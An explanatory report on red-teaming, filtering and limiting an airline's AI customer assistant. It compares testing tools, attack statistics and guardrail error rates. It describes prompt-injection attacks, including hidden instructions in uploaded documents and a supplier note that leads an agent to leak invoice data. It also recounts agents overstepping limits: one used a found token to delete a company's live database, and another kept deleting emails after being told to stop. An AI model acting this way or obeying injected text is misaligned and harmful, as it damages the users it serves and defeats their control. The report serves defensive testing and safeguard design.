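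One rerun is too few to test a fix for an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack worked 10% of the time and the fix did nothing, the system would still pass a single rerun nine times out of ten. The airline would need 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 10%.

### The failures it looks for

The assistant may reveal another passenger's booking, an internal document or its own confidential instructions. Promptfoo also checks whether information from one person's session appears in someone else's. Other tests check for offensive or off-topic replies and for promises outside company policy, such as a discount the airline never offered. The tests are in English unless the user asks for other languages. An international airline should ask for them, because Promptfoo's documentation warns that many models are weaker in languages other than English.

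The attacker is sometimes someone other than the user. A model processes its instructions and the documents it reads as one run of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this indirect prompt injection. The airline wrote its own fare rules, but if its assistant also reads letters that passengers upload to support bereavement claims, people outside the airline are writing part of what the model reads.

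An assistant with tools can also use them for someone who isn't authorised to have the result. The security consultancy NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) demonstrates this on a chatbot that its author, Tanguy Snoeck, built to be vulnerable. The chatbot had three simulated tools, for looking up the weather, fetching company documents and sending email. The test user was allowed to use only the weather tool, but no code enforced this. The application told the model the user's role and relied on it to refuse requests for the other tools.

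In Promptfoo's first results, 93.33% of the tests passed. Snoeck then read the replies and found a failure that the grader had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. Since one test changed the rate by 6.67 points, there were 15 tests and two failures, one of which the grader had caught. In one failure, the user gave a plausible work reason for wanting a confidential price list, and the chatbot replied with what it presented as the file's contents.

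A grader that reads only the replies can also misjudge what the assistant did. An assistant may write that it has issued a refund when it never called the payment tool, or call the tool and not mention it. The airline should therefore attack a copy of its assistant connected to a dummy payment system, and check that system's records as well as the replies.

### Attack success rate and the number of tries

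The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the grader counts as successful. It depends heavily on how many tries each attack gets. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

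| Chance of success on one try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Two testers may report attack success rates of 1% and 63% for the same assistant, because an attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. For an airline, the relevant number of tries is roughly how many a determined passenger could make, which depends partly on how many chats the website lets one person open.

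Two versions of an assistant can also have the same one-try average but different weaknesses. Suppose the airline has 100 attacks. Against one version, every attack works 1% of the time. Against another, one attack always works and the other 99 never do. Both have a one-try success rate of 1%, but with 100 tries per attack, the first version's rate rises to about 63% while the second's stays at 1%. The airline can find and fix the second version's single fault, but the first version is slightly vulnerable to every attack.

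In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran 100 harmful prompts repeatedly while changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. The average success rate on a single try was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became far more spread out as the temperature rose.

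Grader errors also build up over many tries. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies as harmful, then after 100 tries of each attack, about 63% of attacks will appear to have worked at least once, even against an assistant that never failed. Testers therefore have to read the replies flagged as successes before they report the rate.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but a tool that learns from refusals may do better. NVISO cites research in which one such technique needed 16.2 tries on average to break GPT-4o, a model from 2024. That number won't hold for current models, but it suggests that a run limited to five tries would miss many attacks that would succeed with more.

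### What the results can support

One confirmed successful attack is enough to establish a weakness. If the trace shows that the assistant paid a refund it should have refused, the airline has a fault to fix, however rarely the attack succeeds.

Success rates can also be used to compare two versions of the assistant, but only under matching conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, liken careless comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The airline should use the same attack goals, number of tries, settings and grader for both versions. Adaptive attacks can't be matched exactly because the generator writes different follow-ups for each version, but the goals and the limit on tries can stay the same.

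The comparison also needs enough tests. When Snoeck repeated the NVISO exercise with a strategy that refines its attacks, the pass rate fell to 73.3%, with four failures in 15 tests instead of two. The article gives the increase as 10%, which doesn't match its own figures. If the strategy had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in three.

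As with ordinary tests, passing a small number of attack tests is only weak evidence that a system is safe. Promptfoo writes five tests per weakness by default, and even if all five attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%. *Red teaming*, the documentation for another testing tool, Strands Agents, says that a pass "is evidence, not a guarantee".

None of these results measures how often ordinary passengers are harmed. Suppose that 50 of the airline's 100,000 monthly conversations are attacks and that 13% of attacks work. That makes six or seven bad conversations a month, whereas wrongly applying the 13% to all conversations would give 13,000. The airline doesn't know the real number of attacks, which could jump if someone posts a working method online. A low attack success rate also doesn't protect the airline from its chatbot's ordinary mistakes. Jake Moffatt asked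 Air Canada's chatbot an honest question and got a wrong answer, and an attack test might never have included that question.

### Five tools compared

The main free tools differ most in how much information they have about the application. *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) lists licences and release dates as of 9 November 2026. It includes four of the tools below, and developers had changed the code of all four that month.

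| Tool | Maintainer | What it mainly tests | What the user supplies | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Applications and agents, with attacks written to fit them | A connection, a description of the application, company rules, a model to attack and grade | 0.125.1, 25 October 2026 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Models and applications, often over long conversations | A connection, a choice of scenario, often attack goals and scoring | 1.1.0, 4 September 2026 |
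| garak | NVIDIA | Mostly models, against known kinds of attack | The model to scan | 0.17.1, 16 October 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Models and agents, on whatever task the user defines | Test questions, scoring rules and usually some Python code | 0.3.288, 7 November 2026 |
| Moonshot | AI Verify Foundation | Models and applications, with ready-made question sets and attack prompts | A connection and a choice of tests | Not in the index |

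Garak is the quickest tool to start using. It sends a model a large set of "probes" and runs detectors on the outputs, according to its reference documentation. By default, it tries every probe it has. That makes it useful for comparing candidate models before the airline buys one, but the standard probes don't cover the airline's refund rules.

PyRIT takes more work and expertise to use. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes ready-made scenarios that include jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training), data leaks and scams. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), published in June, praised its long adaptive conversations and its logging. It also found that PyRIT does not itself model an agent's permissions or run its tools, so a test of whether an agent exceeds its permissions is partly a simulation. The alliance said that PyRIT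 had no official library of attack patterns and that users had to build their own datasets. Version 1.0 came out in July, so some of these criticisms may be out of date. Rubinlake's *PyRIT*, a consultancy page written after that release, still says that the tool requires security expertise and that someone must check its scores for false alarms.

Inspect is a general evaluation framework that suits teams that want to write their own tests, such as the step-by-step refund checks, and run them the same way every time. Moonshot, which AI Verify Foundation released in 2024, combines question sets with attack testing and is aimed partly at people who don't write code. Moonshot's absence from the index proves little, but an organisation should check the date of its last release before relying on it.

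Promptfoo is the closest fit for the airline because it attacks the whole application and accepts the company's own rules. It is also the only one of these tools that has changed ownership.

### OpenAI buys Promptfoo

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that build and run AI agents. The price was undisclosed, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that the company was valued at 86 million dollars in July 2025. According to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI and is still open source under the MIT licence.

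OpenAI justified buying Promptfoo by arguing that companies putting agents into real work need systematic ways to test them, find risks before release and keep records. It wants to build those tests into the place where developers already work, and it promised to keep developing the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, added in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would continue to support many providers and models. In June, OpenAI (2026) told users of Evals, its own testing product, that it was winding Evals down and recommended Promptfoo instead.

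The worry about OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is that a company selling models now owns a leading tool for finding faults in AI applications, including those built on its competitors' models. TinyFish's *Who owns the trust layer*, a company newsletter, compares this to accounting firms that sold consulting to the businesses they audited. TinyFish is mainly concerned that commercial incentives would slowly shape which failures the tool looks for, rather than that OpenAI would falsify results. The newsletter also gives the best argument for the deal, which is that most teams skip red-teaming because it is outside their normal workflow, so building it in should lead to more testing. Ashley (2026), in *OpenAI Acquires Promptfoo, Gaining 25% Foothold in Fortune 500 Enterprises*, expects Frontier's commercial plans to test the promise to support other providers, and advises companies that use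 several providers to assess the risk of lock-in now. Neither source gives an example of a skewed result.

The MIT licence offers some protection, because anyone may copy the code and develop it separately if OpenAI neglects it, but it protects less against dependence on OpenAI's models. By default, Promptfoo uses those models to write and grade the attacks, and it sends much of the generation to a remote service that OpenAI now owns. Users can switch off the remote service or choose another company's model. According to the documentation, however, locally generated attacks are generally of low quality, and some providers, including Anthropic, may disable an account that generates harmful test cases.

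Like Promptfoo's owner, Microsoft and NVIDIA have an interest in the results of their own testing tools, because Microsoft sells access to models and NVIDIA publishes its own. Inspect and Moonshot come from government-backed bodies. An airline whose assistant runs on an OpenAI model could use a different company's model to grade the attacks and have its staff read a sample of the replies that passed.

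## Filters on inputs and outputs

When an attack test finds a weakness, the airline usually can't retrain the model, so it adds a guardrail. A test runs a few hundred times before release, but a guardrail runs on every message, so an error rate that looks tiny in a test can affect hundreds of passengers a month.

### One message through the filters

Suppose a passenger writes that their mother has died, asks whether they can claim the bereavement fare after flying, and pastes in a credit card number. The application first sends the message to an input filter, which can pass it on, reject it or alter it. Here the filter replaces the card number with asterisks and passes on the rest. The application then retrieves passages from the fare rules. Another filter can check those passages, which matters if the application also searches letters that passengers have uploaded, since these can contain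 hidden instructions to the model.

An output filter inspects the model's reply before the passenger sees it. If the reply states, contrary to the rules, that the passenger can apply after travelling, the application can block it and show a standard apology, correct it by cutting the false sentence or having the model generate another reply, or pass the conversation to a member of staff. Blocking suits a reply that contains someone else's booking, but escalation is better for a wrong deadline because the passenger still needs an answer.

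Products on the market work in much the same way. According to NVIDIA's description, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), its NeMo Guardrails toolkit has separate checks for inputs, retrieved passages, outputs and the custom actions an application takes. Databricks' filters inspect requests and responses and can block or clean them, according to *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* (2026).

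### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a rule in ordinary code, such as a pattern that matches card numbers or a list of banned words. Rules are consistent and cost little to run, but they miss wordings their author didn't foresee, so they suit narrow jobs best. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) argues that explicit rules can give agents with a narrow job stronger safety guarantees without making them less useful.

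A second option is a small classifier that learns from thousands of labelled texts to label new ones safe or unsafe. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, 2026) reports that a compact classifier came close to the accuracy of much larger ones with a seventeenth of the delay. But these filters learn about general harms such as violence and hate speech, not about the airline's refund rules.

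The airline can also write its own policy in plain language, such as "block any reply that promises a refund outside the published window", and have a language model apply it. Staff can then change the filter by editing a sentence. However, results can depend on how the policy is laid out. In tests for *LPG* (2026), reordering the rules changed the accuracy of fast filters of this kind by up to 7.4 percentage points.

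The remaining kind of filter compares a reply with the source documents. It measures the same thing as the faithfulness scores that testers use before release, but on live replies. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer, so a filter that compared the two might have stopped the reply that misled Jake Moffatt. This kind of filter doesn't detect out-of-date documents, so if the airline's folder still holds last year's fare rules, a reply that repeats them faithfully will pass.

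### The score and the threshold

Many filters return a score, and the deployer sets the score at which the application blocks a message. The scales differ by product. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), OpenAI's moderation service returns a number between 0 and 1, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns a whole number from 0 to 7, Google's Model Armor returns a whole number from 0 to 3, and Lakera Guard returns one of five confidence levels.

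Lowering a filter's cut-off, called the threshold, raises its recall (the share of harmful messages it catches) but also its false-block rate (the share of harmless messages it wrongly stops). *Gate AI* (2026), written by the maker of one filter, reports that filter's results at two thresholds. One gives the highest F1, a score that combines recall with the share of blocks that are correct, and the other keeps the false-block rate at or below 1%. A buyer who sees results for only one threshold can't tell how the filter performs at the other.

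Qwen3Guard shows how much a filter's error rates can depend on its settings. It labels each text safe, unsafe or "controversial", and the deployer decides what to do with the controversial ones. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), its recall was 46.75% when controversial texts counted as safe and 83.97% when they counted as unsafe. The paper's figures imply that the false-block rate rose from about 7% to about 46% between the two settings. A threshold's error rates may also change after an update to the underlying model, a problem that *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines.

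### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose that 100 of the airline's 100,000 monthly conversations are harmful, and that its filter has a recall of 84% and a false-block rate of 1%. The filter catches 84 harmful conversations and misses 16. It also stops 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which is 999. Of its 1,083 blocks, only 84 are right, or about 8%. In general:

share of blocks that are right = (recall × harmful) / (recall × harmful + false-block rate × harmless)

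The result depends mostly on the false-block rate, because there are so many more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

| False-block rate | Harmless conversations stopped | Share of blocks that are right, at 84% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 46% |
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.7% |

The table makes the stricter settings look better than they would be in practice, because a real filter would lose recall as the airline raised the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold gives 60% recall and a 0.2% false-block rate. The airline then misses 24 more harmful conversations and stops about 800 fewer passengers by mistake. The lower threshold is worth keeping only if missing one harmful conversation is worse than wrongly stopping about 33 passengers. That is probably true for a leaked booking but not for a swear word, which is a good reason to set a separate threshold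 for each harm.

When faults are more common, a larger share of flags are correct. The LLM judge in the pre-release example wrongly flagged 5% of good replies, yet 32 of its 80 flags were right because 4% of the replies were bad.

The airline should also ask whether a quoted rate applies to a message or a whole conversation. A conversation with five messages and five replies goes through ten checks. If each check has a 1% false-block rate and errors are independent, the filter would wrongly interrupt 9.6% of harmless conversations, or about 9,550 a month. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true number would be lower, but still well above 999.

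### What the comparisons found

Harsh and colleagues at the company Domyn tested 14 publicly downloadable filters on 79,331 texts, of which 43,393 were unsafe. About 85% of the texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection that an automatic tool had scored for toxicity. BeaverTails, a set labelled by people, supplied 11,553, and two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, supplied 257 between them. A text from RealToxicityPrompts counted as unsafe if its toxicity score was above 0.5. This threshold was separate from the filters' own settings.

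Qwen3Guard, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had the best recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe texts. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, missed two-thirds of them, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, with 20 billion, missed 75%. Across all 14 filters, size and recall were almost unrelated. The top three stayed in the same order at toxicity thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, although Qwen3Guard's recall ranged from 71% to 92%.

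Harsh and colleagues conclude that recall is the most important measure, because missing harm is worse than a false block. That is easier to accept for a test where more than half the texts are unsafe than for the airline, where harmful conversations are rare. At a false-block rate of 46%, the airline would stop about 46,000 harmless conversations to catch 84 harmful ones. The rate would probably be lower for questions about baggage, since all the safe texts in the test came from RealToxicityPrompts and some had scored just under 0.5. But even if only texts scoring 0.3 or less count as safe, the published figures imply that Qwen3Guard flagged about a quarter of them.

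A test that left out borderline content gave very different results. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including general models such as GPT-5.2 that they instructed to act as filters. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, again counting controversial texts as harmful, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and blocked no harmless ones. None of the three researchers sells filters, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant.

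The test included only 300 harmless requests, however. By the rule for tests without failures, the true false-block rate could still be about 1% even after a perfect score. For the airline, that would mean 999 wrongly stopped conversations a month.

| Filter | Tested by | Recall | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, controversial counted as unsafe | Harsh and colleagues | 84% | 46% |
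| Qwen3Guard 4B, controversial counted as safe | Harsh and colleagues | 47% | 7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, controversial counted as unsafe | Waibl and colleagues | 95% | 0 of 300 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | Harsh and colleagues | 25% | 7% |
| Lakera Guard, on disguised attacks | Waibl and colleagues | 95% | 82% |

Lakera Guard's 82% comes from a harder task, detecting jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in the kind of language attackers use and still counted them as harmless. Lakera Guard flagged most of them. A company that wants to block anyone who uses such language, whatever they ask for, might consider many of those blocks correct. General models did better, with a median false-block rate of 14%, against 50% for the specialised detectors.

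Some disguises get many harmful requests past nearly every filter. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters, and 17 caught fewer than half. *TRACE* (2026), which tested 18 filters, found that simple codes such as the Caesar cipher also made harmful requests harder to detect.

### Who runs the benchmark

Guardrails AI, which sells filters, published a comparison of more than 20 products in February 2025. *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025) calls the company "a top performer across multiple benchmarks". The leaderboard, Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index*, lists the company's own products as "Best Model" for detecting jailbreaks and for detecting personal data. The company's product also scored highest, at 0.766, among filters that check replies against source documents. The runner-up, from Bespoke Labs, scored 0.752 and took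 about a sixth of the time, so an airline with customers waiting might well prefer it. Waibl and colleagues point out that the vendor's products top most of the index's categories.

The company need not have made anything up. Whoever runs a comparison chooses the test data, the thresholds and how to connect each rival's product, and knows its own product best. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), from the makers of another filter, warns that an unexpectedly low score for a rival may come from the code that connected it to the test. Makers sometimes publish results in which their own filter loses. In *Exstill* (2026), one maker's filter trailed the strongest rival on all four F1 scores, though always within one point. In one test, it raised false alarms on 9.8% of harmless items, against 17.8% to 29.2% for three rival filters.

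It also helps to check whether a company that makes filters sponsored the comparison. Artificial Analysis published one "in partnership with NVIDIA", which makes filters, and says that it did the analysis independently.

Outside testers can skew their results by accident too. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, far ahead of the rest. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the harmful test texts. After they had those texts paraphrased, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

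Independent rankings also disagree. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian filters took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which European Commission researchers built. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, a later version of Granite Guardian came fifth on recall but second on accuracy. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla's documentation for its own testing tools, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same version of the same dataset. The airline would do better to test its two or three favourite filters on its own past conversations than to choose by leaderboard.

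### Filters in other languages

An international airline needs its filters to work in every language its passengers write in. Mozilla tested this for people seeking asylum in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. It wrote 30 scenarios in English, with matching Farsi versions, and collected replies from three language models. Three filters then scored every reply against a written policy, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. Both versions of the policy meant the same thing, so the language should have made no difference to the scores.

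It made a large difference for a filter called Glider, whose score on a five-point scale moved by two points or more in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the reply. GPT-5-nano, a small general model acting as a filter, gave only a pass or a fail, and its verdict flipped in 10% to 21% of cases. A filter called FlowJudge almost never moved, but it was also more lenient than the human reviewer, so it may have been stable only because it passed nearly everything. Mozilla ran Glider and FlowJudge only once each, so some of Glider's swings may be random. One of the researchers supplied all the human scores.

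The filters also gave invented reasons. Glider marked down one reply for misrepresenting terms that did not appear in it. Filters often labelled laws and contact details accurate or inaccurate without being able to look them up.

Mozilla's researchers then gave filters access to web search. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* reports that 35 participants at a conference in June 2026 compared filters with and without search, and that the verdicts matched 90% of the time. Part of the reason may be that one of the models rarely used the search, averaging 0.2 tool calls per run compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The airline has an easier job because it can give its filter the fare rules directly.

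Mozilla's setting also included harms that a general filter is not designed to recognise. For example, advice to contact your home country's embassy sounds harmless but can endanger a political refugee.

### Why a specialised filter can do better

Deployers often worry about content that is harmful only in their own setting. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, so the request may be a step towards fraud, but a general filter is likely to miss it. They trained a filter on 56,653 examples, about a third of them from finance, medicine and law. On a test labelled by experts in those fields, their filter beat WildGuard, a strong general filter, by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on replies. They built the test in much the same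 way as the training data, which probably helped their filter.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Uber engineers, makes a similar point about scope. It describes a filter that works from a list of what each assistant is for, tested on invented assistants for office work, messaging, banking and travel. With only a general description of the assistant, the filter caught 92.6% of attacks but only 57.3% of requests outside the assistant's job. A list of permitted requests raised the share of out-of-scope requests caught to 83.3%, and a revised list raised it to 93.5%. The false-block rate stayed at about 3.6%.

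A list of forbidden requests, used alone, caught 14.5% of out-of-scope requests. Asking an airline's assistant for help with a tax return, for example, is out of scope but harmless, so a list of attacks would not include it.

Using both lists cut the share of bad messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the false-block rate to 8.2%. Pal and colleagues preferred the list of permitted requests alone, and the airline's numbers support that choice. With 100 harmful conversations a month, adding the second list would catch about three more but wrongly block about 4,600 more passengers.

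The other approach is to train a small model for a single application. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, did this at the bank JPMorgan Chase, which had plenty of ordinary questions from users but few hostile ones. One language model generated hostile questions, and another tried to distinguish them from real ones and explained the differences it found. These explanations were used to improve the first model's instructions, and the cycle repeated. The team then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the results. They tested it on questions labelled by people and scored it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe messages.

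The small model scored 0.92 at detecting attempts to manipulate the bank's search tool, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.73. At detecting off-topic questions to another tool, the small model scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45. The second result is less impressive because 154 of the 200 test questions were safe, so a filter that passed everything would have been right 77% of the time, and the small model was right 76% of the time. Another model wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, and more careful ones might have improved its scores.

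Most of the gain seems to come from training on the right examples. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3Guard model on 80% of their main set of labelled conversations, which raised its accuracy on the rest from 77.0% to 89.2%. They also built a system that sends each conversation to separate expert filters for different harms. It was also 89.2% accurate, though the expert filters helped somewhat in naming the type of harm. On conversations from two sources absent from the training data, the retrained Qwen3Guard's F1 for unsafe content was 46, against 91 on familiar ones. A different mix of safe and unsafe conversations may explain part of that gap, but a filter that an airline trains itself will probably do worse on conversations unlike its training data.

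Harsh and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that general filters beat specialised ones. But their main example was a hate-speech filter tested on eight kinds of harm. It caught only 16% of unsafe texts, which is unsurprising for a filter built to detect hate speech.

### Uber's figures from live use

Data on error rates in live systems are scarce, so Uber's are valuable. Pal and colleagues report that, across various assistants in production, Uber's filter wrongly blocks content less than 1% of the time and wrongly allows it less than 2% of the time.

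They also describe how they label live conversations. A stronger model reads the conversation and the description of the assistant's job, without access to the filter's decision, and predicts whether the assistant should have allowed it. Reviewers settle the cases where that model and the filter disagree, and check a sample of those where they agree. Checking that sample is the only way this method can find mistakes that both models make. Test examples that the team wrote already have labels.

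Pal and colleagues don't say how many conversations they reviewed, over what period or for which assistants, and they give no margins of error. They also don't say what the 2% is a share of. On their benchmark, the equivalent rate is a share of the messages that the filter should have blocked. If the production rate is calculated the same way, the filter catches over 98% of those messages. If it is a share of all messages, it is very weak evidence that the filter works, because at the airline, where one conversation in a thousand is harmful, a filter that allowed everything would wrongly allow only 0.1%.

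Both production rates are better than the filter's results on Uber's benchmark, where it wrongly blocked 3.6% and wrongly allowed 4.7%. The benchmark contains many deliberately difficult cases, while most real customers ask ordinary questions. The model Uber chose let through 15% of a set of general attacks during selection, so the 2% probably wouldn't hold against determined attackers. The figures also count the filter's wrong decisions and don't measure harm to customers.

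### Delay and refused requests

Because passengers wait while the filters run, Uber wanted at least 90% of filter calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Commercial models reached over the internet couldn't do this consistently. The smallest model Uber tried on its own servers was fast enough but approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests. Uber settled on a larger model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and answers with a single token. In a load test, its median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, excluding network time.

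Filters that write out their reasoning are much slower. One took 792 milliseconds per check, and *RealGuard* (2026) cut that to 57 milliseconds with a design that reasons without writing text. An output filter adds another delay, because the application can't show a reply as the model writes it unless the filter checks the reply in pieces.

Cost is a smaller problem at the airline's scale. If each conversation has five replies, the airline has 500,000 replies a month to check. At the prices Waibl and colleagues measured, this would cost about 475 dollars a month with GPT-5.2 and about 43 with Qwen3Guard. The two had similar recall on replies, and neither blocked a harmless one. However, GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds per reply, while Qwen3Guard took 0.13. Larger deployers may care more about price. *SafePyramid* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 was the best general model at applying written policies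 but cost far more than several models with comparable scores.

For the airline, the greater problem is refusing people with ordinary questions. A passenger may ask how to pack a hunting rifle, or whether a death by suicide qualifies for the bereavement fare. Both questions are legitimate, but they contain words that a general filter associates with harm. Waibl and colleagues suspect that many specialised filters react to surface features like these. A passenger who gets a standard refusal may phone the call centre, or give up and miss the deadline for a refund. The airline can reduce this problem by sending such messages to staff instead of blocking them. If it sent staff all 1,083 flagged conversations in the earlier example, at three minutes each, they would spend about 54 hours a month on them.

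Before a new filter blocks anyone, the airline can run it in what Uber calls shadow mode, where the filter records its decisions without enforcing them. Staff can read everything it would have stopped and count the mistakes, which gives the false-block rate directly. Recall is much harder to measure this way. The 16 missed conversations would be among nearly 99,000 that passed, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. To estimate recall, the airline has to send the filter harmful messages of its own, including the attacks it saved from red-teaming.

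## Permission limits, human approval and shut-off for agents

An output filter checks text, but the airline's assistant can also do harm through its actions. Suppose it refunds 180 euros on a non-refundable ticket and tells the passenger that the money is on its way. The filter would probably pass this reply, because it is polite and contains no private data. Even if the filter blocked it, the payment system would already have sent the money.

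Checking each action helps, but a harmful action can look acceptable on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

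### How an agent deleted a company's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database and backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment (a separate copy for testing) when it hit a problem with login credentials. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that the agent found an access token (a digital key) stored elsewhere and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

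Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* identifies several weaknesses outside the model. The token was meant for a limited job but gave broad permissions. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and nothing at that level separated the test system from the live one. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data. A narrower token or a confirmation step might have prevented the deletion, and a recent backup elsewhere would have made it much less serious.

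Some rental firms could not find records for customers who were arriving to collect cars. The Indian Express reported a partial restore with significant gaps, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. Most of the story comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. But the agent ran a destructive command despite a rule against doing so unasked. Crane concluded that system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

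### Checks between the model and the payment system

The airline therefore has to enforce its limits in ordinary code outside the model. The model only writes a request with a booking and an amount, and the refund tool's code decides whether to pay.

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly produced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys. If the airline's assistant has its own account at the payment system, staff can see which refunds it made and can disable it without locking out the call centre.

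The guidance also recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs. For example, the assistant's account could be limited to refunding the card that paid for the ticket, with no power to make other payments or change bookings. A fraudster who talked the assistant into a refund would then gain much less.

The tool should check permission at every request. In one scenario from the guidance, a customer-support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to the agent, and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance also warns of the "confused deputy", where a user with few rights gets an agent with many rights to act for them. For example, a passenger can't open a stranger's booking, but the assistant may be able to. The refund tool can prevent this by taking the passenger's identity from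 the website login and rejecting any request for a booking that isn't theirs, regardless of the model's output.

The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A tool that can pay out unlimited money is not low-risk, but a strict cap on payments reduces the risk.

### The most the refund tool can lose

With a cap on each refund and a limit on how many the tool can issue, the airline can calculate its worst case:

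maximum loss = cap per refund × refunds per hour × hours until someone stops it

Suppose the cap is 200 euros per refund, the limit is 50 refunds an hour, and a fault makes the assistant grant every refund it can. If it starts overnight and staff find it four hours later, the airline can lose 200 × 50 × 4 = 40,000 euros. If an alarm shuts the tool off within five minutes, the loss is at most about 830 euros.

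The five-minute figure holds only if the tool spaces refunds 72 seconds apart. If it only counts refunds in the past hour, all 50 could go out in the first minute, at a cost of 10,000 euros. Adding a limit of five refunds in any five minutes would keep the loss to 1,000 euros.

A cap on each refund also fails if the assistant can issue several for the same ticket. For example, it could pay a 900-euro refund as five refunds of 180 euros. In simulated attacks for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting payments this way worked until the system also limited the total over a period of time. The airline therefore also needs to limit total refunds per booking and per passenger.

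The hourly limit must also be high enough for legitimate refunds. If 10,000 conversations a month are about refunds and every one ends in a payment, that averages about 14 payments an hour. A limit of 50 would cover most busy days but not a storm that cancels dozens of flights, so requests above the limit should go to staff.

The formula counts only money that the refund tool pays out. It leaves out leaked bookings and refunds that the assistant wrongly refuses.

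### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

The time to stop an agent includes the time someone takes to notice the fault and decide to act. The switch should cancel the assistant's keys at the payment system, because an agent may ignore a message telling it to stop. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

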